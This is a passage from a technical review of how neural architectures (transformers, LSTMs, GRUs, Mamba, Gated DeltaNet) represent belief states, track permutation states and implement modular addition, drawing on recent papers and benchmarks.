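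Later that year, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) made a proper comparison in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*. They trained transformers, LSTMs, GRUs and plain recurrent networks on three processes. One was Mess3, and they chose the other two because no HMM with finitely many hidden states can generate them, so a belief can't be a finite list of hidden-state probabilities.

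A single qubit, the basic unit of quantum computing, has enough memory to generate the Bloch Walk, a process that emits four kinds of token. An observer's belief about that qubit takes two real numbers. The Moon process has no finite generator, classical or quantum, but three-dimensional vectors suffice to predict it. The networks' activations are ordinary real numbers, so nothing quantum happens in the networks themselves. The update rule has the same form as for an HMM, except that the entries of η and T⁽ˣ⁾ need not be probabilities.

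This generalisation also explains why a linear map is the natural one to look for. The probability of any future is a linear function of the belief vector:

Pr(future | w) = η⁽ʷ⁾T⁽ᶠᵘᵗᵘʳᵉ⁾1.

If one history's belief vector is halfway between those of two others, its predictions for the entire future are also halfway between theirs. Different generators can produce the same data, but the belief vectors of their smallest versions differ only by a linear map, so the process determines the geometry up to such a map.

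For each network, Riechers and colleagues fitted one map from the joined activations of all layers to the belief vectors. They then compared the angles between pairs of mapped activations with the angles between the corresponding true beliefs. R² was between 0.99 and 1.00 for transformers and LSTMs on all three processes. Untrained networks gave poor fits. Fits to approximate beliefs based on only the last three tokens were also poor, with R² between 0.42 and 0.56 on the Bloch Walk and 0.36 on the Moon process.

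This is the best evidence so far that two very different architectures arrive at the same belief states. But it doesn't show that the networks are alike in other ways. The test fits a separate map to each network, which discards whatever the activations contain besides the belief, and it joins all the layers, which hides where the belief is. An LSTM and a transformer could both score 1.00 even if most of their activations represented quite different things. Riechers and colleagues expect the way an architecture carries out the update to affect how it generalises beyond its training data.

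### How attention approximates the update

The belief update is recursive, but attention only adds up contributions from separate tokens. Piotrowski and colleagues examined how a single-layer transformer handles this on Mess3. They found that the activations between attention and the MLP formed a fractal clearly different from the fractal of belief states. The MLP then warped this fractal into the fractal of belief states.

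They explain the intermediate fractal by a constrained belief update, in which every token makes its own correction to the initial belief π, regardless of the other tokens:

r = π + Σₛ [Pr(current state | token s) − π].

The two-state process shows how this differs from Bayes' rule. A "0" that has just arrived raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.73, a correction of 0.227. Each later step multiplies that correction by 0.8, because the state may have switched, so the correction from a "0" one step back is 0.182.

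| Tokens so far | Exact belief in A | Initial belief plus separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0, 1 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 0, 0 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.90 | 1.05 |

The separate corrections don't account for a second "0" being less informative once the observer already leans towards A. After three zeros, their sum isn't even a valid probability. The sum still differs between these histories, so a nonlinear function can turn it into the right answer, and the MLP computes that function.

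In the trained transformers, attention to a token n steps back was roughly proportional to (1 − 3x)ⁿ, where x is the probability that Mess3 moves to any particular other state. Old evidence loses its value at the same rate in that process. With x = 0.15, each further step back multiplies attention by about 0.55. The constrained formula matched the intermediate geometry well when each state emitted its own token between 20% and 60% of the time, and less well outside that range.

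The formula also implies that a single attention head will fail when x is above 1/3. The process then tends to leave its current state, and 1 − 3x is negative, so a token should count for a state at one step and against it at the next. A single head can't produce this alternation because attention weights can't be negative. Transformers with one head did represent the belief states incompletely and predicted worse. Transformers with two heads used opposite vectors for the same token, one head for the positive contributions and the other for the negative ones, and recovered the predicted geometry. Here a small change in architecture affected how well the network represented the world, and its predictions worsened along with the representation, as the main argument implies.

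*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that Mamba's activations form clusters corresponding to the corners of the belief simplex, as in transformers, but more gradually across layers. In transformers, the correlation between activations and the uncertainty of the belief rises sharply in the later layers, whereas in Mamba a linear fit improved slowly, from an R² of 0.025 at the first layer to 0.40 at the ninth. The paper suggests that such geometry may be a "universal attractor" for architectures that route information according to content. An R² of 0.40 leaves most of the variation unexplained, so the Mamba result is much weaker evidence than the comparison between transformers and LSTMs.

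### Does next-token loss force a full belief state?

All these networks learned only to predict the next token, whereas a belief state determines the probabilities of all future tokens. Shai and colleagues explain the difference by noting that two histories may give the same prediction now but different ones after a few more tokens. A network that no longer distinguishes the two histories will then predict less accurately.

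This argument is compelling for a recurrent network, because the network can't recover a distinction that its state vector has lost. Shai and colleagues cite a theorem by Shalizi and Crutchfield, which implies that a recurrent network with the lowest possible next-token loss must retain all the information about the past that helps predict the future.

A transformer can look back at earlier tokens. In RRXOR, it could ignore the first bit until it has to predict the third, then use attention to retrieve both earlier bits. Training does reward an earlier position for computing something that later positions use, but the later positions could also compute it themselves. The last layer is a clearer case because only the output depends on it. That layer can drop whatever the next prediction doesn't need without making the prediction worse, which is consistent with the absence of the RRXOR beliefs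 there.

Shai and colleagues therefore only hypothesise that, in a transformer that predicts as well as possible, the layers at each position must together contain the full belief state. Their experiments agree with this, but next-token loss doesn't obviously require it. They also mention a transformer, whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand, that predicts RRXOR perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so gradient descent must have favoured the linear solution in the networks they trained.

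The argument's other weak point is its assumption of near-perfect prediction. In the two-state process, a network that remembers only the latest token assigns a probability of 0.64 to a third "0" after two zeros, when the correct probability is 0.69. This error raises the expected loss at that point by about 0.005 nats, on top of an unavoidable loss of 0.62. A network that remembers the earlier token and one that doesn't could therefore have almost the same loss.

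Shai and colleagues note that for a board game or a natural language, the belief simplex would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a transformer could represent it only in compressed form. The theory doesn't yet determine which distinctions a network should lose first. Some networks, for example, group game positions by their legal moves, and some architectures cannot track certain states at all. The argument therefore allows architecture to have a large influence on which states an imperfect predictor merges.

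### A walker on a grid

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* tests the argument in a case where prediction is practically perfect. A walker starts at the centre of a grid, takes 20 steps up, down, left or right, and has to end at a fixed place. The networks receive up to eight moves and predict the next one. Apart from these constraints the walk is random, so its future depends only on the current position and the number of steps taken. For example, if a walker has to return to the centre and is two squares to the right of it with 12 steps left, it moves left with probability 0.34, right with 0.17, and up or down with 0.24 each, whatever route it took there.

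The study uses three versions. Walker L has to return to the centre, walker D has to end four squares to the left or right of it, and walker O has to return to the centre past four obstacles. The obstacles block every sideways step from the centre and from the squares two steps to either side. These three squares have the same next-step probabilities but differ in the probabilities of later steps, like the degenerate belief states of RRXOR.

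In transformers, the first attention block averages over all the moves so far with nearly equal weights. It writes opposite vectors for opposite moves, so the average is a linear function of x/t and y/t, the walker's displacement divided by the number of steps. A separate code for each position in the sequence supplies the time, approximately as log t. Averaging discards the order of the moves and keeps what matters for the future. An attention head with random weights also averages almost uniformly, because its scores start close to zero, so this stage probably comes partly from the architecture.

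The study probes the activations for these three features and also fits linear maps from the features to the activations. The second test is much stricter, because it measures how much of the activations the features account for. Directly after attention, these three numbers explained between 86% and 99% of the variance in activations with at least 32 dimensions.

The attention stage was nearly the same for all versions of the task, with CKA between 0.95 and 0.97 in most comparisons. CKA was lower for one-layer transformers trained on walker O, though never below 0.72. The attention stage also distinguished the three squares that have identical next-step probabilities. The MLP then turned the position into next-step probabilities, and here the networks differed more. CKA between the networks for walker L and the one-layer networks for walker O fell from 0.82 after attention to 0.43 after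 the MLP.

For comparison, the study trained 60 LSTMs and GRUs with one or two layers and between 16 and 256 units per layer. They predicted as well as the transformers, except that the smallest networks did slightly worse on walker O. Probes could also read the position and time from them, but the same three features explained only 48% to 79% of the variance in their hidden states. The recurrent networks closely resembled one another, regardless of type and size. Their CKA with the transformers was about 0.5 to 0.7 on walkers L and D and lower on walker O.

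The study concludes that the geometry of a world model depends on architecture as well as on prediction, but this needs some qualification. The reverse fits used activations averaged over all routes to the same position at the same time, so any remaining variance must also depend on position and time, but nonlinearly. Both architectures distinguish the same states. They differ in format and in whether one stage is devoted to position. On the ladder of equivalences, this difference is close to an invertible nonlinear map and well short of a different partition of histories.

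The comparison also favours the transformer, which has several stages to choose from. The stages of a single transformer had low CKA with each other, so any score between architectures depends on which stage is used. A recurrent network's hidden state has to both support the next prediction and carry the position forward, so the network is less likely to have a stage that contains only the position. The study trained one network per configuration and didn't test any of them on longer walks or new conditions, where a difference in format could start to matter.

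### Agents that reach many goals

Prediction is only one use of a world model. Kim (2026) points out in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* that an internal state can suffice to predict future observations and still lack distinctions that affect rewards. An exact belief state suffices for both if the rewards depend only on the hidden state and the agent knows how the environment works. A different theorem, about agents, comes closer to establishing that every architecture must learn the world.

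Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that anyone who can query a sufficiently capable agent can recover a world model of its environment from the agent's choices alone. A world model here is an approximation of the transition probabilities, P(next state | state, action). The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent observes the state fully, chooses its actions deterministically, and, for every goal made up of at most n successive sub-goals, succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability.

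The proof offers the agent choices between incompatible goals. Suppose that an action sometimes opens a door, and that the agent can aim either for the door to open at most k times in a series of attempts or for it to open more often than that. A competent agent chooses the likelier outcome. By raising k until the choice changes, an experimenter learns roughly how often the door opens. If P is the true transition probability, the error of the reconstruction is at most

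√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent that can pursue 51 successive sub-goals, the error is at most 0.1. An agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate would need 101 sub-goals for the same guarantee. For very rare transitions, the error can be large compared with P, so the agent may know little about them. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent only aims at the immediate next state, its choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

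They tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random and don't observe the whole state, and doesn't require them to be as general.

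The theorem holds for any architecture because it uses only the agent's choices. For the same reason, it implies very little about the agent's internal structure. Richens and colleagues say that it doesn't establish whether or how the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. A lookup table of the right actions would satisfy the theorem, though it has no world model in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense. If a transformer and a recurrent network made the same choices, the method would recover the same transition probabilities from both, however differently the two networks represented those probabilities.

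## World states that some architectures cannot track

Accurate prediction requires distinguishing between certain histories, but an architecture may be unable to compute those distinctions. A recurrent network updates its state once per token, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers regardless of sequence length. In some environments, that number is probably too small for long sequences. A transformer would then have to merge states that a recurrent network can keep apart, so the learned world model would depend substantively on the architecture.

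### Three cups and eight moves

Researchers usually study the problem with permutations, which are rearrangements of a fixed set of objects. Suppose three cups stand in the order ABC and each token is one of two moves. Move s swaps the first two cups. Move c puts the last cup at the front and shifts the other two one place to the right. The network must output the order after every token, as in the S3 task from Jiang's experiments.

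Take the sequence s, c, c, s, c, s, c, c. A recurrent network can carry the current order forward and update it eight times:

ABC → BAC → CBA → ACB → CAB → BCA → CBA → ACB → BAC.

Each update has to wait for the previous one. But any two successive moves amount to a single rearrangement, whatever the order of the cups beforehand. For example, s followed by c always swaps the first and last cups. A network can therefore combine the moves in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on:

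| Layer | Stretches of the sequence | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | Swap first and last; swap last two; swap last two; shift left |
| 2 | Moves 1–4, 5–8 | Shift right; swap first and last |
| 3 | Moves 1–8 | Swap first two |

If the combined effect of eight steps is to swap the first two cups, ABC becomes BAC, and a transformer can reach that answer in three layers. Each further layer doubles the length covered, so ten layers are enough for 1,024 tokens. However, the number of layers needed still grows with sequence length, and a transformer's depth is fixed before training.

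### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Complexity theorists describe such limits with circuits of simple logic gates. A problem belongs to the class TC0 if circuits of some constant depth solve it at every input length, and the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in that length. Each gate may take any number of inputs and test whether most of them are 1, so a shallow circuit can count. In the class NC1, each gate takes at most two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the length, as it does when a network combines moves in pairs. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Theorists conjecture that some problems in NC1 are not in TC0, but nobody has proved it.

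Tracking which of the 120 possible orders five cups are in, a task called S5, is NC1-complete, which means that any problem in NC1 can be rewritten as a sequence of rearrangements of five objects. If constant-depth threshold circuits could solve S5, they could solve every problem in NC1, and the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 are different classes would be false.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) prove in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that Mamba and similar state-space models, like transformers, can compute only functions in TC0. Because Mamba's update is linear and diagonal, an early token contributes to the current state through a product of ordinary numbers, which a constant-depth circuit can compute without computing the intermediate states. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer or Mamba network of fixed size can track five cups through sequences of every length. The proof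 doesn't apply to LSTMs and GRUs, because their nonlinear updates don't reduce to such products. In their experiments, one-layer recurrent networks easily learned the five-cup task, whereas linear state-space models needed more layers as the sequences grew longer.

This limit applies to sequences of unbounded length. For any fixed length, a transformer with enough layers can track the state by combining steps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. Seven layers are enough for 100 tokens. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) reports one 12-layer transformer that tracked the order of five objects over 100 tokens with about 90% accuracy.

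The three-cup task doesn't reach the limit. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) uses a theorem by Krohn and Rhodes to explain why. Any task with finitely many states breaks down into elementary parts, which are writing a value once, overwriting it, counting modulo a prime number, and certain rearrangements that do not break down further. A task without such rearrangements is called soluble. Parity requires counting modulo 2, and the three-cup task combines counting modulo 2 with counting modulo 3, so both are soluble.

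The paper proves that an idealised transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve every soluble task and, if the conjecture holds, no harder finite task. The idealised transformer spreads its attention equally over the best-matching tokens, and its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. The exact limit for ordinary softmax attention at that precision is unknown. At lower precision, softmax transformers cannot even solve every task that consists only of overwriting values.

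### A change of sign and a rotation

Mamba has difficulty even with parity, a much simpler task than tracking five cups, in which the network must report whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. A single number h can track parity if the network multiplies it by −1 for each 1 and by 1 for each 0, because the sign of h then depends only on whether the count is odd. Mamba's multipliers lie between 0 and 1, so during a long run of 1s, h moves steadily towards a limit instead of alternating.

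These multipliers are the eigenvalues of the update matrix. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, showed that linear recurrent networks cannot compute parity at every length if all their eigenvalues are non-negative and their arithmetic is exact. The remedy can be very small. Gated DeltaNet (GDN), a linear recurrent layer used in several large hybrid language models, multiplies its state by the matrix I − βkkᵀ, where the network computes β and the unit vector k from the current token. The eigenvalues are 1 and 1 − β, so none is negative as long as β stays between 0 and 1. If designers allow values up to 2, the layer can use β = 2 and k = (1, −1)/√2, which gives

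(I − 2kkᵀ)(h₁, h₂) = (h₂, h₁).

One update can now swap two stored values, as a move swaps two cups. According to a later proof by Merrill and colleagues, this wider range lets GDN solve every finite state-tracking task, including S5. So when an experimenter reports that "linear recurrent networks" cannot track some state, the cause may be the range allowed for one parameter.

*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses rotation instead. It treats the state as complex numbers, which is equivalent to rotating pairs of real numbers by an angle that depends on the token. For parity, each 1 in the input rotates the state by a half-turn, from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) or back. Rotations by a third of a turn count modulo 3. Mamba-3 solved synthetic arithmetic tasks almost perfectly, while Mamba-2 and a version of Mamba-3 without the rotations did no better than guessing. The comparison between the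 two versions of Mamba-3 is especially informative because they differ mainly in the rotations. However, rotation mainly helps with soluble tasks such as parity, so it is not a general solution for five cups.

Tests on ordinary text might not have revealed the problem. Lahoti and colleagues point out that earlier state-space models also used complex numbers, and that designers gradually simplified the update to a single real multiplier in Mamba-2 with little loss in language-modelling performance. Two architectures can therefore predict text about equally well but differ in which states they can track.

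The eigenvalue result also has exceptions. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* describes a GDN with non-negative eigenvalues that distinguishes odd from even lengths by using numerical rounding. The limit may not be noticeable on short sequences, and Jiang's Mamba networks did represent parity over 40 tokens.

### Shortcuts in transformers

In 2022, Liu and colleagues showed that transformers can simulate automata, machines with finitely many states, using far fewer layers than there are tokens. They called these solutions shortcuts. One shortcut combines moves in pairs, and it works for any automaton if the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the sequence length. Soluble tasks also have shortcuts with a constant number of layers, which often consist of counting.

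In one task, each token either gives a square a quarter turn or flips it over. The square has eight possible orientations. If these are the only two moves, the orientation depends only on whether three counts are odd or even: the number of turns, the number of flips, and the number of flips at even positions in the sequence. Zhang and Li used probes to recover these counts from networks trained on the task. Attention can compute such counts in parallel, without following the square from one orientation to the next. The counts still distinguish all eight orientations, so in this case the transformer's world model could have the same content as a step-by-step recurrent network's, but in a different format.

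The shortcut depends on which moves are available. When Zhang and Li allowed any of the square's eight symmetries as a token, transformers with two to six layers tracked the exact orientation for only a few tokens. After that, the models narrowed the eight orientations to two and did no better than guessing between them. Both versions of the task used the same type of architecture, so failure on the second is not evidence that transformers cannot represent a square.

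Transformers with the same architecture can also learn different algorithms. In 2025, Li, Guo and Andreas identified two algorithms in language models that track permutations. The associative algorithm combines stretches of the sequence, much as in the three-layer example. The other first determines the parity of the total rearrangement, which is whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps. This halves the number of possible orders, and the model then combines stretches to choose among those that remain. A model using this parity algorithm usually continues to get the parity right long after it has lost the exact order. Zhang and Li trained four 12-layer models on the three-object task and found the associative pattern in three and the parity pattern in one. In a separate set of eight models of the same size, seven tracked parity for longer than the exact order.

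Greater depth extended the tracked length in that set, but much less than the theoretical shortcut would allow. Zhang and Li trained models with 3, 4, 7 and 12 layers on sequences of 100 tokens. The median model's accuracy first fell below 98% at token 6.5, 9, 15 and 39, respectively. Pairwise combination could cover 8 tokens with three layers and all 100 with seven. The deeper models also had more parameters, and training lasted only 10,000 updates, so these results don't show the maximum length that each depth could track.

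### Which states the networks merge

A transformer that loses track of the exact state can still track part of it. Zhang and Li trained a four-layer transformer for five million updates on the 24 orders of four objects. It tracked the exact order for about nine tokens. Beyond the sixteenth token, it got the parity right 99.67% of the time, but when the parity was right, the order was right only 8.28% of the time. This is close to 1/12, the rate expected from a network that tracks parity and guesses among the 12 orders left. The permutations of four objects form a soluble group, so an idealised transformer of sufficient fixed depth could solve the task. The network's failure after so much training looks more like a problem of learning than of expressivity, although four layers may be too few.

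Parity comes first because it doesn't depend on the order of the tokens. A network can compute it from how often each move occurs, and attention is well suited to computing such totals. Zhang and Li prove that, for sequences of at least three tokens, these counts determine a particular coarse version of the state and nothing finer. In most of their standard experiments, the transformers learned exactly this version. At positions where the transformers lost the exact state, shuffling the earlier tokens barely changed the outputs. For the 60 even rearrangements of five objects, the counts determine nothing about the final order, and the transformers were right 1.65% to 1.68% of the time, which is chance level. Some transformers did learn finer, order-dependent states when the set of moves was restricted.

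These coarser states are examples of cosets. A subgroup H is a set of rearrangements closed under combination and reversal, such as all rearrangements that leave objects A and B in place. If q is the total rearrangement so far, the right coset Hq is the set of all rearrangements produced by applying a member of H and then q. In this example, the coset contains every order in which A and B are where q puts them. A network that tracks only the coset tracks where A and B are, but not how the other objects are arranged.

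A recurrent network can easily maintain this summary, because the next move and the current places of A and B determine their next places. But the summaries of two stretches can't always be combined. Suppose the first half of a sequence takes A to the third place. The summary of the second half records only where the objects that start in A's and B's original places end up, so it may not show where A goes from the third place. Parity can be combined by adding the parities of the two halves. Mathematicians call a subgroup normal if its cosets can be combined in this way. Zhang and Li prove that any exact summary of the state that can be updated step by step groups states into right cosets, and that the subgroup must be normal if the summaries of arbitrary stretches can be combined.

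This suggests that recurrent networks could learn the objects' places one object at a time, while transformers that combine stretches of the input could not. The experiments with five objects agree with that prediction. The middle column shows how many of the 120 orders of the objects remained possible at each sustained stage of training.

| Network | Orders left possible at successive stages | Final accuracy |
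|---|---|---|
| Transformer, five runs | 60 | About 0.02 |
| LSTM, first run | 60, 10, 2 | 0.50 |
| LSTM, second run | 24, 6, 2 | 1.00 |
| LSTM, third run | 60, 4 | 0.49 |
| GRU, first run | 60, 12, 3 | 1.00 |
| GRU, second run | 60, 12, 3 | 1.00 |
| GRU, third run | 60, 12, 3 | 0.33 |

The stage with 60 orders is parity. The second LSTM skipped it and learned the places of one object, then two, then three. The GRUs learned parity first, then added the place of one object and then of a second. Zhang and Li trained the LSTMs for 8,000 updates, the GRUs for 16,000 and the transformers for 74,219, so the transformers did not fail for lack of updates. But the comparison isn't fully controlled, because the GRUs remained at parity when trained at a higher learning rate, and Zhang and Li chose the lower rate after seeing that result. They describe the difference as one they observed, not one the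 architectures make inevitable.

On three smaller tasks, including the one with four objects, all 36 LSTMs and GRUs reached the exact state. Mamba-2 behaved more like a transformer. In six of nine two-layer runs at the higher learning rate, it learned the coarse state that depends only on counts and then guessed among the remaining possibilities. Tracking the exact state here may therefore depend on nonlinear recurrence rather than on recurrence in general.

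Results differed again for bilinear recurrent networks, which multiply a linear function of the old state, entry by entry, by a linear function of the input, then rescale the result. Of the 30 runs on ten tasks, ten passed through the coarse state based on counts, eleven passed through finer states that can be combined, and nine had no detectable stage. Any stage that did appear emerged at nearly all positions at once, whereas transformers and LSTMs extended it gradually along the sequence. The bilinear networks also used a different optimizer and input encoding, which may explain some of the contrast.

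A network could produce coset-like outputs without representing cosets internally, so Zhang and Li also intervened on six LSTMs and GRUs trained on the 60 even rearrangements of five objects. During training, each network passed through a stage at which it tracked the places of two objects, which have 20 possible combinations. The average hidden states for these combinations differed mainly along three directions in four networks and seven in the other two. When only the components along those directions were copied from one sequence into another, the next 50 predictions followed the first sequence's coset 90.0% to 99.9% of the time, nearly as often as when the whole layer was copied, so the networks were using the coarse state. In the four networks with three directions, the 20 averages formed an almost regular dodecahedron, and each move corresponded to a rotation of it. The task explains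 this geometry, because the even rearrangements of five objects have the same structure as the rotations of a dodecahedron.

Adding feedback can bring a transformer closer to the recurrent pattern. Zhang and Li trained transformers on the four-object task while feeding the output of the last block back into the first block at the next position, in four rounds. One of three seeds passed through a coset stage whose summaries cannot be combined, and it did so again when they repeated the run. The feedback also added computation, so this small experiment doesn't isolate the effect of recurrence.

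### Training on short sequences, testing on long ones

StateBench, the benchmark introduced with *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, tests these limits at much greater lengths. Each problem is a sequence of updates to named variables, and the network must identify the variables' final values. The four levels of difficulty come from the same source sequences, so they have the same number of variables and the same positions of updates. Networks with 275 million parameters were trained on sequences of 8 to 256 updates and tested on sequences of up to 64,000.

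| Level and typical update | Transformer | GDN, no negative eigenvalues | GDN, negative eigenvalues allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| r-trivial: write a constant once | Accuracy falls on longer sequences | Accurate at all lengths | Accurate at all lengths |
| Aperiodic: overwrite a value | Accuracy falls on longer sequences | Accurate at all lengths | Accurate at all lengths |
| Soluble: add to a value, modulo N | Accuracy falls on longer sequences | Accurate at all lengths | Accurate at all lengths |
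| General finite: swap two variables | Not fully learned even at training lengths | Accurate only up to training lengths | Accurate to about ten times the training length |

On the first three levels, transformers with rotary position information remained accurate up to about ten times the training length, while those without position information failed as soon as sequences exceeded the training length. Hybrids of attention and GDN behaved much like their GDN layers.

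The table broadly agrees with the theory, with some exceptions. GDN without negative eigenvalues did better on soluble tasks than the result of Grazzi and colleagues suggests. GDN with negative eigenvalues can express a solution for swaps that works at every length, but it didn't learn one in training. Transformers also struggled with writing a constant once, although in theory they can do it. Expressivity results establish which solutions exist for some choice of weights, but not which solution training will reach.

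Pretrained language models are further from their theoretical limits. On the benchmark, Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, and a hybrid version that contains GDN layers with negative eigenvalues both reached only about 90% accuracy on overwriting. Both were at chance on swaps at every length, even in the best of six text formats. The hybrid's architecture can express the swap task, so its failure must have another cause, such as the training data or the optimisation.

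Frontier models did better, but not at every length. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, performed well when variables were written once or overwritten. On soluble tasks and swaps, their accuracy fell to chance at lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The models are proprietary, and the test doesn't separate the effects of architecture from those of training, so the results are weak evidence about architecture.

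In all these cases, the networks that merged states also predicted worse, as the argument about perfect predictors implies. Architecture affects whether a network can learn to predict accurately at a given sequence length. On shorter sequences, the same networks may predict equally well and distinguish the same states.

### Writing the state down

The TC0 limit applies to a transformer that must answer immediately after reading its input. If it can write intermediate steps, it can work through the three-cup example by writing the order of the cups after each of the eight moves. At each step, attention retrieves the last written order and the next move, and a fixed number of layers combines them. The written text serves the same purpose as a recurrent network's state. The same procedure works for five cups and any number of moves, if the transformer has enough precision to find the right tokens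 and can write one step per move.

Written reasoning removes the limit on depth, but long sequences then take a lot of computation and give the model more chances to make a mistake. If a model performs each step correctly with probability 0.999 and never corrects a mistake, it will complete 1,000 steps without error only about 37% of the time. Failure on a long tracking problem therefore doesn't show that a model with written reasoning is unable to express the required computation.

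Written steps also change where an experimenter should look for the world model. After the fifth move, the order of the cups is in the text, and the transformer doesn't need to represent it again until it computes the sixth. A probe at the end of the original input might find no trace of the final order, even though the model later reports it correctly.

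## Modular addition in different networks

Modular addition is much easier than tracking five cups over a long sequence, which only some architectures can do. A network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and n − 1 and outputs their sum modulo n. With n = 12, this is the arithmetic of a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Transformers and much simpler networks can all learn the task perfectly, so any difference between them is in how they compute the answer. In 2023, researchers reported that changing a transformer's attention changed the algorithm it learned, but two studies from 2025 dispute this.

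### The Clock and the Pizza

Both algorithms place the numbers on a circle. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/n and represent the number a by the point

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa).

At frequency 1, the numbers go around the circle in their usual order. At frequency 2, consecutive numbers are twice as far apart, so for n = 59 the neighbours of 0 are 29 and 30. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls this circular structure a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

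The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. Nanda, Chan and colleagues described it in 2023 after taking apart a one-layer transformer. The coordinates of the summed angle are products of the original coordinates:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

The network then compares this point with every candidate answer c and gives it the score

Clock score = cos w(a + b − c),

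which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum. Attention can supply the multiplication, because it multiplies vectors by weights that themselves depend on the input.

The Pizza algorithm, which Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *The Clock and the Pizza*, needs no multiplication of the inputs. It averages the two points:

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

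The midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose angle is half that of the sum. Half the angle is not enough to identify the answer. On a clock face, 1 + 1 and 7 + 7 both give 2, but their midpoints lie at 1 and 7, on opposite sides. Doubling the angle brings them together, and the score becomes

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c).

The doubling takes place in the layer of neurons that follows. Each neuron applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how such a layer can double an angle t. A neuron that responds most strongly to the angle φ adds most to the scores of answers at the angle 2φ. If the neurons' preferred angles are spread evenly around the circle, their sum approximates an integral:

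∫ ReLU[cos(t − φ)] cos(2φ − wc) dφ = ⅔ cos(2t − wc).

With t = w(a + b)/2, the right-hand side is the Clock score times a constant. In the transformer that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the neurons' sum differed from the integral by only 3% to 5%. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same doubling in two-layer networks that simply add the two embeddings.

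The factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| is the Pizza's weakness. Take n = 59, frequency 1 and the inputs 30 and 0, which lie almost opposite each other. Their midpoint is close to the centre, and the factor is

|cos(30π/59)| ≈ 0.03.

The correct answer, 30, then scores only 0.00015 higher than 31, so a small error elsewhere in the network could easily reverse their order. The inputs 15 and 15 have the same sum, but their factor is 1 and the margin is about 0.006. At frequency 2, however, the inputs 30 and 0 are neighbours and their factor is above 0.99, so using several frequencies at once can make a network less vulnerable to such errors.

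Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing circles from the embeddings of a trained Pizza network. The network answered 32.8% of all sums correctly with one circle left and 91.4% with three. With only one circle, accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the formula predicts. A Clock network with three circles still answered every sum correctly.

### What attention and width changed

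For their main experiment, Zhong and colleagues varied how much of a transformer's attention could respond to the input. If M is the matrix of learned attention weights and J a matrix of ones, the network used

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J.

At α = 1 this is an ordinary transformer. At α = 0 the attention weights are constant, so attention can only add the inputs. Two measures distinguished the algorithms:

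- Gradient symmetricity compares how an output score responds to small changes in E_a and in E_b. The Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the two responses are identical, whereas in the Clock they generally differ. A typical Pizza network scored 99.4% and a typical Clock network 33.4%.
- Distance irrelevance is the variation in the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the variation among all pairs. It is low for the Pizza, where the difference largely determines the score. The same two networks scored 0.17 and 0.85.

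In one-layer transformers of width 128, the algorithm changed sharply from Pizza to Clock as α increased. Wider networks switched at a higher α. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width benefits the linear layers more than attention, whose weights remain single numbers. If so, knowing that a network is a transformer isn't enough to predict its algorithm, because two networks of different widths could learn different algorithms even with the same type of attention.

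These results cover a minority of the trained networks. By Zhong and colleagues' criterion, 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. The criterion may be too strict, because it requires each of the four directions in which the embeddings vary most to be almost a pure wave of one frequency. A network with ordinary circles would fail if one of these directions mixed two of them.

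### The claim of one abstract algorithm

Yip and colleagues found an early sign that the two categories were less distinct than they seemed. They studied networks with constant attention, which should implement the Pizza. Yet the Pizza formula explained 86% of the variance in the output scores of their main example, and the Clock formula 98%. The reason was a weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the neuron's main frequency. It adds a term proportional to

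−cos w(a − b) × cos w(a + b − c),

which is strongest in favour of the correct answer exactly where the main term fails. For 30 and 0 at frequency 1, the factor −cos w(a − b) is almost 1. A network without the Clock's multiplication can therefore produce scores that look like the Clock's, and a measure based only on output scores, such as distance irrelevance, can't establish which algorithm produced them.

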